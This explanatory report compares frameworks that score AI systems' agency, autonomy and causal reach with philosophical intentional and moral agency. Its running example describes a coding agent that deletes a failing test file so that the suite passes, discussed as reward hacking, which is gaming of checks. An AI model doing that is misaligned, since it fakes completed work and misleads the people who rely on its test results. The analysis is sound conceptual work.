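# Descriptive Measures of Agency in AI Systems and How They Differ from Intentional and Moral Agency

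## Two meanings of agency

The word *agency* has two meanings in artificial intelligence. The descriptive meaning is the degree to which a system shows agent-like properties, such as how long it runs without human direction, how much it can change in its surroundings, and how far its behaviour tends towards some outcome. Researchers also call this *agenticness* and have built scales and formulas to measure it. In philosophy and ordinary speech, an agent is someone who acts for reasons and can often be held responsible for the result. Because the two meanings share a vocabulary, readers can easily mistake a high agenticness score for a finding about a mind.

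In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run commands, to fix a bug in some payment software. One automated test keeps failing. The agent repeatedly edits the code and reruns the tests, and on the fifth round it deletes the file that holds the failing test. Every remaining test passes. One engineer reads the log and writes, "The program removed a test file, and the next run showed no failures." Another writes, "The agent deleted the file to make the tests pass."

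Both engineers report a deletion and a change in the test results, and the log records both. Some critics would object even to the verb "delete". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that anyone who speaks of an AI system "acting" or "deciding" has already assumed that it has agency and doesn't merely behave. That seems fair for "decide" but too strict for "delete". Programmers said that scripts delete files long before anyone asked whether a script has a mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry recognises a very broad sense in which anything that changes another thing acts on it.

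The word "to" can be read in two ways. On a thin reading, it means that the agent deletes the file when the test fails and leaves it alone otherwise. An engineer could check this by running the same task many times, with the test failing in half the runs. On a richer reading, it means that the agent aimed to make the tests pass, used deletion as a means, and acted for that reason. The reruns would not settle whether this is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a human example, in which someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. On one standard view, this is a single event, intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". Philosophers dispute whether the coding agent's deletion is intentional under any description.

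A third engineer might write that the agent cheated, which also blames the agent. Engineers have a related technical term, *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on the reward signals used to train coding agents, applies the term to output that passes the tests without solving the task, which anyone can check. But the paper also distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary gaps in the tests by saying that the agent "actively" exploits leaked information to game the evaluation. The word "actively" is convenient shorthand, but it adds a purpose, and almost an accusation, to an engineering definition. Whether anyone is at fault for the deleted file depends partly on facts outside the log, such as who gave the agent permission to delete and whether the programmer had told it to leave the tests alone.

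### Four questions and four examples

So the engineers' sentences conflate four questions: how agent-like the behaviour is, whether the system acts for reasons, whether it can deserve blame, and whether its interests count morally.

Logs, experiments and facts about deployment provide direct evidence on the question about behaviour. The question about reasons concerns *intentional agency*, the capacity to act for reasons, which philosophers usually explain in terms of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Blame presupposes *moral agency*, the capacity to be subject to moral demands and responsible for meeting them. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

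An entity can have one kind of agency without having another. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives infants and complex animals as examples of intentional agents that are not moral agents. Hardly anyone concludes from this that an infant's interests do not matter. Causing harm is also not enough to make an entity blameworthy. According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), responsibility requires agency structured by reasons and commitments.

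The question about reasons is the least settled of the four for present systems. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states. On those definitions, it finds good grounds to credit many AI systems with both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts "as-if" talk of goals and memory but requires separate support for each stronger claim about intentionality, consciousness or moral competence. Much of this disagreement is about the minimum a state must do to count as a belief.

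Four systems serve as test cases throughout this report. A household thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. A factory robot sorts parts from a conveyor belt all day with no operator. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses such robots as an example of machines that are highly autonomous but affect little beyond the product they make. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chooses moves on a board. The coding agent reads, edits and deletes files, runs commands, and continues until it reports the task finished or someone stops it.

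### From the textbook agent to weak and strong agency

The thin meaning is the older one in English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded use of "agent" is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant "a force capable of acting on matter". Computer scientists adopted a definition nearly as broad. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), counts as an agent whatever one can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, the parts that carry out actions, to act on them. Russell and Norvig present the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and explicitly not as a way to divide agents from everything else. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. A later edition of the chapter gives the example of a pocket calculator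 that "chooses" to display 4 when given 2 + 2, and comments that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

The 1995 chapter describes agents by their percepts, actions, goals and environment. The test cases fit most of that format without strain:

| System | What it takes in | What it can do | Outcome an observer might assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Switch the heating on or off | A room at 20 °C |
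| Factory robot | Camera image of the belt | Pick up a part, drop it in a bin | Every part in the right bin |
| AlphaGo | Position on the board | Play a legal move | A won game |
| Coding agent | Request, files, output of commands | Edit, delete and run files | A fixed bug, or a passing test suite |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. In law and government, the word keeps its ordinary sense. A thermostat set to 20 °C always turns the heating on at 17 °C, so π(heating on | 17 °C) = 1. When one test is still failing after four attempts, the coding agent's policy might give a probability of 0.90 to making another edit, 0.08 to asking the programmer and 0.02 to deleting the test (the numbers are made up). The policy describes the deletion completely as behaviour, without attributing a purpose to it.

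A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and an observer can model a system as trying to raise that number. For the thermostat, one could write u(T) = −|T − 20|, so that a room at 19 °C gets −1 and a room at 15 °C gets −5. For AlphaGo, one could assign 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. These numbers need not exist inside the machine. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a *performance measure*, a standard of success that outside observers impose, and note that the agent need not represent its goals. Their square-root program gets every answer right without any explicit knowledge of the measure by which they judge it.

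The last row of the table shows why the deleted file is disputed. The deletion achieved nothing if the observer assigns "a fixed bug" as the goal, but it worked perfectly if the goal is "a passing test suite". Russell and Norvig described this problem in a 1995 footnote, warning that a clever cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects will bring in more dirt each morning and clean it up.

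In their survey of agent research, *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and distinguished two uses of it. The *weak* notion requires four properties. Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention and having some control over one's actions and internal state. Social ability means exchanging messages with other agents, and possibly people, in some communication language. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding in time, and pro-activeness means taking the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding. The *stronger* notion adds concepts that people more usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

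The list of properties for weak agency reflects a time when researchers pictured agents as software processes passing messages. AlphaGo has no communication language, so on a strict reading it lacks weak agency, as does the thermostat. The coding agent plausibly has all four properties. The stronger notion is also less demanding than it sounds. A system meets it if its builders either implement it with mental concepts or merely *conceptualise* it with them, so almost any system that an engineer finds useful to describe as believing and wanting can qualify. Strong agency in this sense is therefore not the same as intentional agency, and having "obligations" in its design documents does not make a system blameworthy.

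Wooldridge and Jennings take their account of mental description from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do, based on its physical state, its design, or the most rational move given its goals and information. He calls the third the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that someone using this stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will further those desires in light of those beliefs. From this stance, one expects the thermostat to turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett (1971) calls the choice of stance pragmatic and says it does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or is a moral agent.

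### How "agentic" came to name a degree

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that only the weak notion of the two from 1995 survived in AI research, mostly as autonomy plus goal-directedness. They think this is a loss and want to put belief and desire back in the definition, in mathematical form. Most of the field instead began to ask how much of an agent a system is.

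*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this idea of a spectrum to Wooldridge and Jennings, but their survey distinguishes two usages and lists further attributes without offering a scale. By 2023 the graded vocabulary was explicit. Chan and colleagues call agency the property, "agent" the role and "agentic" the adjective, and name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, including long-term planning. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) finds that recent authors increasingly prefer "agentic" to "agent" because the noun is ambiguous. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that the adjective also lets an author describe a system as strong on one property and weak on another.

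*Language-model agents* made a scale attractive. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers make it an agent by running it in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. In the deleted-file case, the scaffold sends the model the programmer's request, the model produces a command, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then produces the next command.

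Much of what looks like the agent's character comes from this outer layer. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that inserts instruction and persona files into the model's input on every turn. By default, OpenClaw also prompts the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and see whether anything needs attention. When an agent answers an email unasked, its apparent initiative, or pro-activeness in the 1995 definition, may come from this scheduled prompt.

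The definition with the closest fit to such systems came from OpenAI in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define the degree of agenticness as how far an AI system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They break it into four components:

- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
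- **Environmental complexity:** how complex the settings are in which it succeeds, for example whether they cross domains, involve many parties or stretch over a long time.
- **Adaptability:** how well it copes with novel or unexpected circumstances.
- **Independent execution:** how reliably it reaches its goals with limited human intervention or supervision.

The thermostat scores high on independent execution and low on everything else. AlphaGo's goal is very hard for a human, but its environment is simple. Shavit and colleagues rate a system that plays any board game expertly above a chess-only system in environmental complexity. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo scores low on that measure however well it plays, because it plays only Go. The coding agent's scores depend on its scaffold, since Shavit and colleagues observe that code execution and web browsing raise a language model's scores.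 The scores therefore describe the whole system, and the same model can score differently in different scaffolds.

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between "agents" and a model like GPT-4. They assume only that one can model the system as having goals, including goals a user gives it. They also distinguish agenticness from the generality of a system's capabilities. This distinction is harder to accept because their first component of agenticness includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

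Some graded accounts of agency set a minimum requirement. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a spectrum of "functional agency" for systems that generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper excludes thermostats because they cannot adapt, whereas Russell and Norvig's definition includes them. The two accounts differ in what they require for agency, and no discovery about thermostats could resolve that difference.

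The graded accounts of agency are mostly explicit that they do not concern minds or moral status. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, moral patienthood and self-motivation. Chan and colleagues state that their paper is not about the moral agency or consciousness of machines, and that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility away from humans. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn software engineers that their technical term "agentic AI" means something rather different from "agency" in philosophy.

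Authors who agree on the disclaimer still differ over whether to use the word "agency". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* deliberately avoids it because of its philosophical weight. Chan and colleagues deliberately keep it, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Their reason is good, but the choice has a drawback. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes how speakers can let the public hear the rich meaning of a term and retreat to the technical one when challenged. A disclaimer also doesn't help people who never read it. Shapira and colleagues explain near the start of their paper that when they say an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, they mean that its reports and observable behaviour fit that description, and that they make no claim about its inner states. Someone who saw the sentence quoted without that note would take it to describe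 an honest mistake.

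## Scoring a system on several dimensions of agency

A yes-or-no definition of agency sorts the four test systems badly. Russell and Norvig's definition counts all four as agents, even the thermostat. A stricter definition that excludes the thermostat may still put AlphaGo and the coding agent in the same class, though AlphaGo can only choose moves in a board game and the coding agent can delete a company's files. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Dung, makes the general objection that if nearly everything is an agent, or only humans are, and agency has no degrees, the concept cannot describe how two machines differ.

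Wilson and colleagues object that a single scale of levels presents autonomy as one spectrum when it has several dimensions. Many researchers therefore score a system separately on several properties, and these scores make up its *profile*. A profile can show that one system runs longer without help while another has more power over its surroundings, and it leaves open whether either is "more of an agent" overall.

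### Four characteristics that raise agency

Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. Their four characteristics increase it, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
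- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows their references, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and goes through the related work on its own. WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and may not be able to specify them.

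Chan and colleagues connect this to principal-agent theory in economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent with different information and incentives, without specifying how to do it. The deleted test file fits this pattern because the programmer asked for a bug fix without specifying a method, and so did not rule out deleting the file.

Their treatment of the factory robot is less convincing. They separate agency from autonomy, which they take to mean operating without a human operator for a long period, and they conclude that many factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency" because the robots affect only the product. But the sorting robot moves parts with no human in between, and it behaves as if someone had designed it to get every part into the right bin. It should therefore score well on two of the four characteristics, even if it scores poorly on the other two.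 They deny it agency because its effects are narrow, but narrowness isn't one of the four characteristics. Directness of impact concerns whether a person stands between action and effect, and a very direct effect can be trivial. Since they had already rejected a binary definition, it would have been more consistent to conclude that such robots have "little agency".

### Levels and profiles

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat causal reach, which they call efficacy, as a separate dimension. They compare seven definitions of an agent from AI research and settle on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They find the first three in every definition, and add generality although some definitions do not mention it.

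Each property has levels from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. At level 1 the system performs a single automated task. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions from its principal (the person or group it acts for). At level 5 it works with no oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change with how consequential its setting is, so a system that only observes gets 0 in any setting.

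On goal complexity, a system scores 1 if it pursues a single goal directly and 2 if it pursues one through a longer sequence of actions. It scores 3 if it breaks a goal into subgoals, 4 if it balances and sequences many subgoals, and 5 if it generates goals without limit. On generality, a system scores 1 for handling one task, 2 for closely related tasks, 3 for several different domains, 4 for most human cognitive domains, and 5 for all of them.

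Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are now old (the two language models date from 2022 and 2024), so the numbers illustrate the method but are not a guide to current products. The framework is still in use, and *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, keeps the same four dimensions.

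AlphaGo's row shows how much a score depends on the wording of the scale. AlphaGo gets only 2 for goal complexity because it pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves. It would score much higher on Shavit and colleagues' component of the same name, which partly measures difficulty for a human.

Efficacy causes a similar problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo, on the grounds that its answers influence what people think and decide. Dung also has a dimension called efficacy, but counts only effects that need no human mediation. On that definition, a language model that only outputs text has no efficacy, while a program that acts in a virtual game world has a little. The two schemes thus seem to rank AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 in opposite orders on a property with the same name, even before scores on different dimensions are combined.

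### Memory, learning and idle time

Other schemes include properties that these leave out. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compile metrics and benchmarks under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (roughly, consistency over time through memory). The dimensions come from Bent's earlier paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted*, which combines a profile with minimum requirements for counting as an agent. A system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue adaptive goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its surroundings.

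Only systems that pass get a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each dimension. A robot vacuum cleaner reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence, since it stores maps and returns to its charger. It reaches only the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals. Learning is its weakest dimension because the robot cannot improve with experience.

The entrance test is harder to apply than the levels. Bent gives a robotic arm that picks parts from fixed locations as an example of threshold agenticness, but the test excludes systems with "fixed optimization targets", which seems to rule out both that arm and AlphaGo.

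*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) focuses on what a system does when nobody has given it a task. The scale has seven dimensions: thinking without a prompt, persistence over time, dealing with the environment, social behaviour, creative work, self-awareness and forming goals. Each dimension gets two scores from 0 ("dormant") to 5 ("sovereign"), an *active* score for when a user is engaging with the system and an *ambient* score for when it is idle.

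An ambient score of 4 requires passing the *Idle-Gap Test*. The tester removes every trigger (user prompts, scheduled jobs and events in the environment) and watches for activity. A system that then produces nothing can score at most 3. Scheduled activity earns a 2, and a response to an outside event earns a 3 if it adapts to the context.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 2.29 in the active band and 0.57 in the ambient band. All its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. Airi, a companion program, was the only one of the six systems to pass the Idle-Gap Test, averaging 3.71 and 3.86 in the same two bands. Presgraves developed Airi and was also the only rater. He based Airi's scores on about eleven months of direct interaction, and the other five systems' scores mainly on public documentation. Presgraves discloses all of this, but the comparison between Airi and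 the other systems still carries very little weight.

Airi's ambient scores also depend on how timers are treated, because the program runs partly on one. Presgraves does not count a timer as a trigger if it only allots computing time and the content of what follows comes from the system's internal state. A rater who rejected this rule would cap the affected scores at 2. The rule seems too generous for language models, whose output can seldom be predicted from the fact that a timer went off. OpenClaw's half-hourly prompt, described earlier, might also qualify for this exemption if its checklist were open-ended enough. The test would then mostly detect whether a developer had connected the model to a clock and given it somewhere to store its state.

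The table compares these schemes with Dung's, which has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. "Yes" means that the scheme gives the property its own dimension.

| Property | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Lassiter and Bent | Presgraves | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running without human direction | Mostly within directness of impact | Yes | Yes | Across the scale, especially when idle | Yes |
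| Effect on surroundings | Directness only | Yes | Skill in perceiving and acting | Perception and tool use | Yes |
| Freedom over method | Yes | Within autonomy | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| Goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term planning | Yes | Within goal complexity | Within learning and adaptation | Within goal formation | Yes |
| Memory and consistency over time | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
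| Learning | No | No | Yes | No | Within autonomy |
| Range of tasks | No | Yes | Within learning and adaptation | No | No |
| Social and creative behaviour | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Behavioural test only | No | Yes |

Goals are the only property that all five schemes score as a separate dimension, but the schemes measure different things. Chan and colleagues look for behaviour that fits an objective, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess the number and difficulty of subgoals, and Presgraves, at the upper levels, looks for objectives that no user supplied. AlphaGo does very well on the first measure, moderately on the second and badly on the third.

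Intentionality, in the last row, is Dung's term for the capacity to act for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons are together sufficient for it. It is therefore a dimension of intentional agency in a scheme that otherwise mostly describes behaviour. Lassiter and Bent use the same word for something much less demanding. They list a test of "intentionality" that rates behaviour from 0 to 4 on qualities such as foresight and volition. A high score on that test would not show that a system has reasons in Dung's sense.

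### Whether the dimensions are independent

Dung argues that the five dimensions are conceptually separable, except that a system needs a minimum of goal-directedness before the other four apply. A robot that chose its movements at random could move and knock things over without help, but its behaviour would serve no purpose, so it would not meet this minimum. On Dung's view, a system that does meet it could score high on any of the other four dimensions and low on the rest.

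Experimenters can vary one dimension at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments with scenarios that vary an AI system's autonomy while holding its efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. The paper uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, so any effect of "greater agency" it reports is better read as an effect of greater autonomy.

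In working systems, the dimensions tend to be correlated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that better reasoning would raise both autonomy and goal complexity. Bent expects better memory to improve both a system's model of its environment and its ability to learn. The vacuum cleaner is a counterexample, since it remembers its maps but doesn't learn from experience. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems and Presgraves six, which is too few to estimate how strong the correlation is.

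Some of the overlap comes from the metrics themselves. The *Tool Dexterity Index*, one of the metrics in Lassiter and Bent's compendium, adds 1 for each best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and 0.5 each time the system ignores a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. If the coding agent has ten opportunities, uses the best tool seven times, misuses one once and ignores a better one twice, it scores (7 − 1 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

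Lassiter and Bent list this index under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. They also list computing cost per completed task under both goal-directed behaviour and learning, although a system can become cheaper to run without learning anything. If an evaluator used the compendium to fill in a profile, listing the same measure under two dimensions would create a correlation between them.

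### Whose profile it is

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles dynamic and recommend reappraising them for each deployment. Like Shavit and colleagues' scores, profiles change when developers add tools, memory or stronger reasoning to the same model. Putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users also sharply raises its efficacy, even if the software stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open the question of when such changes make it a different agent.

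The published scores already depend a good deal on how systems are deployed. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy partly because people have to start and end its games and enforce tournament rules, which is unrelated to how it chooses moves. ChatGPT, running a much newer model than the one in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, averages only 1.57 in Presgraves's active band. Presgraves regards the underlying model as highly capable and attributes the low score to the product, which mostly waits for user input.

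A usable profile of the coding agent would have to state the model version, the scaffold, the permissions and the date. If the programmer withdraws permission to delete files, the agent's efficacy may fall even though the model has not changed. A score for the model alone, such as "this model has an autonomy of 3", is therefore incomplete.

### Adding up the levels

The levels in all these schemes are *ordinal*, meaning they rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. Level 4 is above level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2, and a step in autonomy may not equal a step in generality. Adding or averaging levels assumes that the steps are equal in both cases. Presgraves concedes that nobody has established either assumption for the Autonomous Agency Scale, and recommends the separate scores over the averages.

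*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* shows how adding scores from different dimensions can make a system's classification depend on a single point. It scores AI products from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions and adds the scores in two groups of four, "cognitive agency" and "environmental agency", with 6 points as the threshold for high agency. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, gets 8 for cognitive agency and 6 for environmental agency, so it is classified as a "complex agent". If it had scored one point lower on how continuously it runs, it would have been classified as a "research agent", the type that cannot act in its environment, even though Operator fills in online forms. Some of the scores are informed estimates because the companies do not publish the details.

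One of the four cognitive dimensions is *normative alignment*, or how well a system follows social and ethical norms. OpenAI's research tool Deep Research gets 2 of its 7 cognitive points there. If Deep Research lost its safety training and stopped taking norms into account, its total would drop to 5 and it would be classed as a "simple agent". It would be odd to conclude that this made it less of an agent. Following norms may well matter for moral agency, but this total gives it the same weight as reasoning.

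Even where every dimension is reasonable, the weights can decide the ranking. Take Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table and, for the sake of argument, treat the levels as ordinary numbers. Write the total as

S = w_A·A + w_E·E + w_C·C + w_G·G,

where A, E, C and G are the levels for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.25, Waymo gets 0.25 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 2) = 3.5 and Claude gets 0.25 × (3 + 3 + 4 + 3) = 3.25.

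An economist who wants to know how many kinds of work a system might affect could give generality a weight of 0.5, autonomy and efficacy 0.2 each, and goal complexity 0.1. Waymo then gets 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.0, and Claude gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1. Since the two tie on goal complexity and differ by one level on each of the other dimensions, Claude scores higher whenever w_G is greater than w_A + w_E. A road-safety regulator would have good reason to choose weights that put Waymo first, and neither choice of weights is a finding about the systems.

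Changing the spacing between levels has the same effect. With equal weights, the sums are 14 for Waymo and 13 for Claude. Someone might argue that moving from related tasks to several different domains is a large step, and count generality levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7. This keeps the levels in the same order but raises Claude's sum to 15.

Dung offers a way to compare systems without adding their scores across dimensions. "System A has higher agency than system B" is true if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, the speaker should say which dimension they mean. Applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, this rule ranks three of the six possible pairs: Claude above ChatGPT-3.5, Claude above AlphaGo, and Waymo above AlphaGo. These rankings hold for any positive weights on the dimensions and any spacing of the levels that preserves their order.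 The other three pairs, including Waymo and Claude, have no overall order.

The rule leaves half the pairs unranked, and it will usually rank fewer still as researchers add dimensions. This matters little for most decisions about which systems need oversight, because they concern one property at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy to decide how closely to monitor a system, efficacy to set safety requirements, goal complexity to judge how hard its behaviour will be to check, and generality to decide whether rules for a single industry are enough. A regulator could require continuous monitoring at autonomy level 4 without deciding whether a self-driving car is more of an agent than a chatbot.

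## Autonomy and causal reach

A rule that starts at autonomy level 4 works only if the people who apply it measure the same thing. Someone who asks how autonomous the coding agent is might want to know any of four things:

- **Capability:** how hard a task it could finish with nobody helping.
- **Design:** how far its developers built it to run without a person, and where they made it stop and ask.
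- **Permission:** how much a particular user lets it do unasked.
- **Use:** how long and how freely it runs in practice.

One product can show very different degrees of autonomy at the same time, depending on whether an evaluator looks at capability, design, permission or use. For example, a coding agent's model might be capable of rewriting a whole payment module alone, but its scaffold requires approval before every command unless the user changes the setting. The programmer has switched approval off for edits but kept it for deletions, and the agent stops after two minutes because the request was vague. Measuring all four would require test tasks for capability, source code for design, the user's settings for permission and logs for use.

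### Five levels defined by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their five levels describe the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, environment and request the same across all five. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

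| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work in parallel on a shared plan, and the user can take over any task. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction and preferences along the way. |
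| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. If the coding agent had been at level 4, it might have asked the programmer to approve deleting the test file, provided that deletions counted as consequential. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and that a disengaged user may approve them without reading the requests. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a low level does not guarantee that a person is involved.

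They separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to formulate an intention and carry it out. Their use of "agency" comes closer to causal reach than to intentional agency, because a footnote defines "intention" broadly enough to include any impetus for action, and in their examples an agent's agency depends on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency in this sense, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction is useful because developers can limit each separately, by removing a tool or by requiring the agent to ask before using it.

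Feng and colleagues also want to separate autonomy from capability, but the test they propose partly mixes the two. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent reaches the threshold, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. An agent built never to consult anyone could score below 5 because its model is weak, and it would move up with a better model in the same scaffold. The test would then measure how much help the agent needs, which depends mostly on capability.

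### Inspecting the scaffold

An agent's design is partly visible in its source code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the scaffold's code without running the agent, which is cheap and avoids the risk of an accident during the test. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building language-model agents. One of its settings controls when an agent waits for human input, and an inspector can read in the code whether it is set to "always", "terminate" or "never".

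The full scheme has five attributes, each with a lower, middle and higher level of autonomy. Three concern oversight: how freely the agents in a system interact, whether they consult a person, and how well anyone can see what they are doing. The other two concern impact: what actions the system can take, and how well its environment contains them. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight reached the higher level for actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code, and seven reached it for human involvement because their agents never consulted the user.

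The raters' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters would agree half the time by chance, 0.64 corresponds to 82% agreement. Agreement was similar on human involvement (0.65) but only 0.30 on actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the code an inspector reads may not show everything the system can do.

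Actions and environment are part of causal reach, which Feng and colleagues would not count as autonomy. Under the AutoGen scheme, an agent counts as more autonomous when it gains a tool, even if a person still approves every step. Cihon and colleagues include impact because they start from existing rules and standards, some of which consider the environment as well as human oversight. An inspector interested only in autonomy could use just the three oversight attributes.

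Even the human-involvement setting can be misleading. One agent may chat with the user while directing several others that never consult anyone, and the code would still show a person in the loop. Cihon and colleagues also wonder whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suspect the answer depends on what the person is approving.

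### What users permit and what agents do

Settings and logs belong to the companies that run the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on interactive use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. It also draws on 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that Anthropic's customers built.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. If so, they grant more permission without giving up oversight.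 But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

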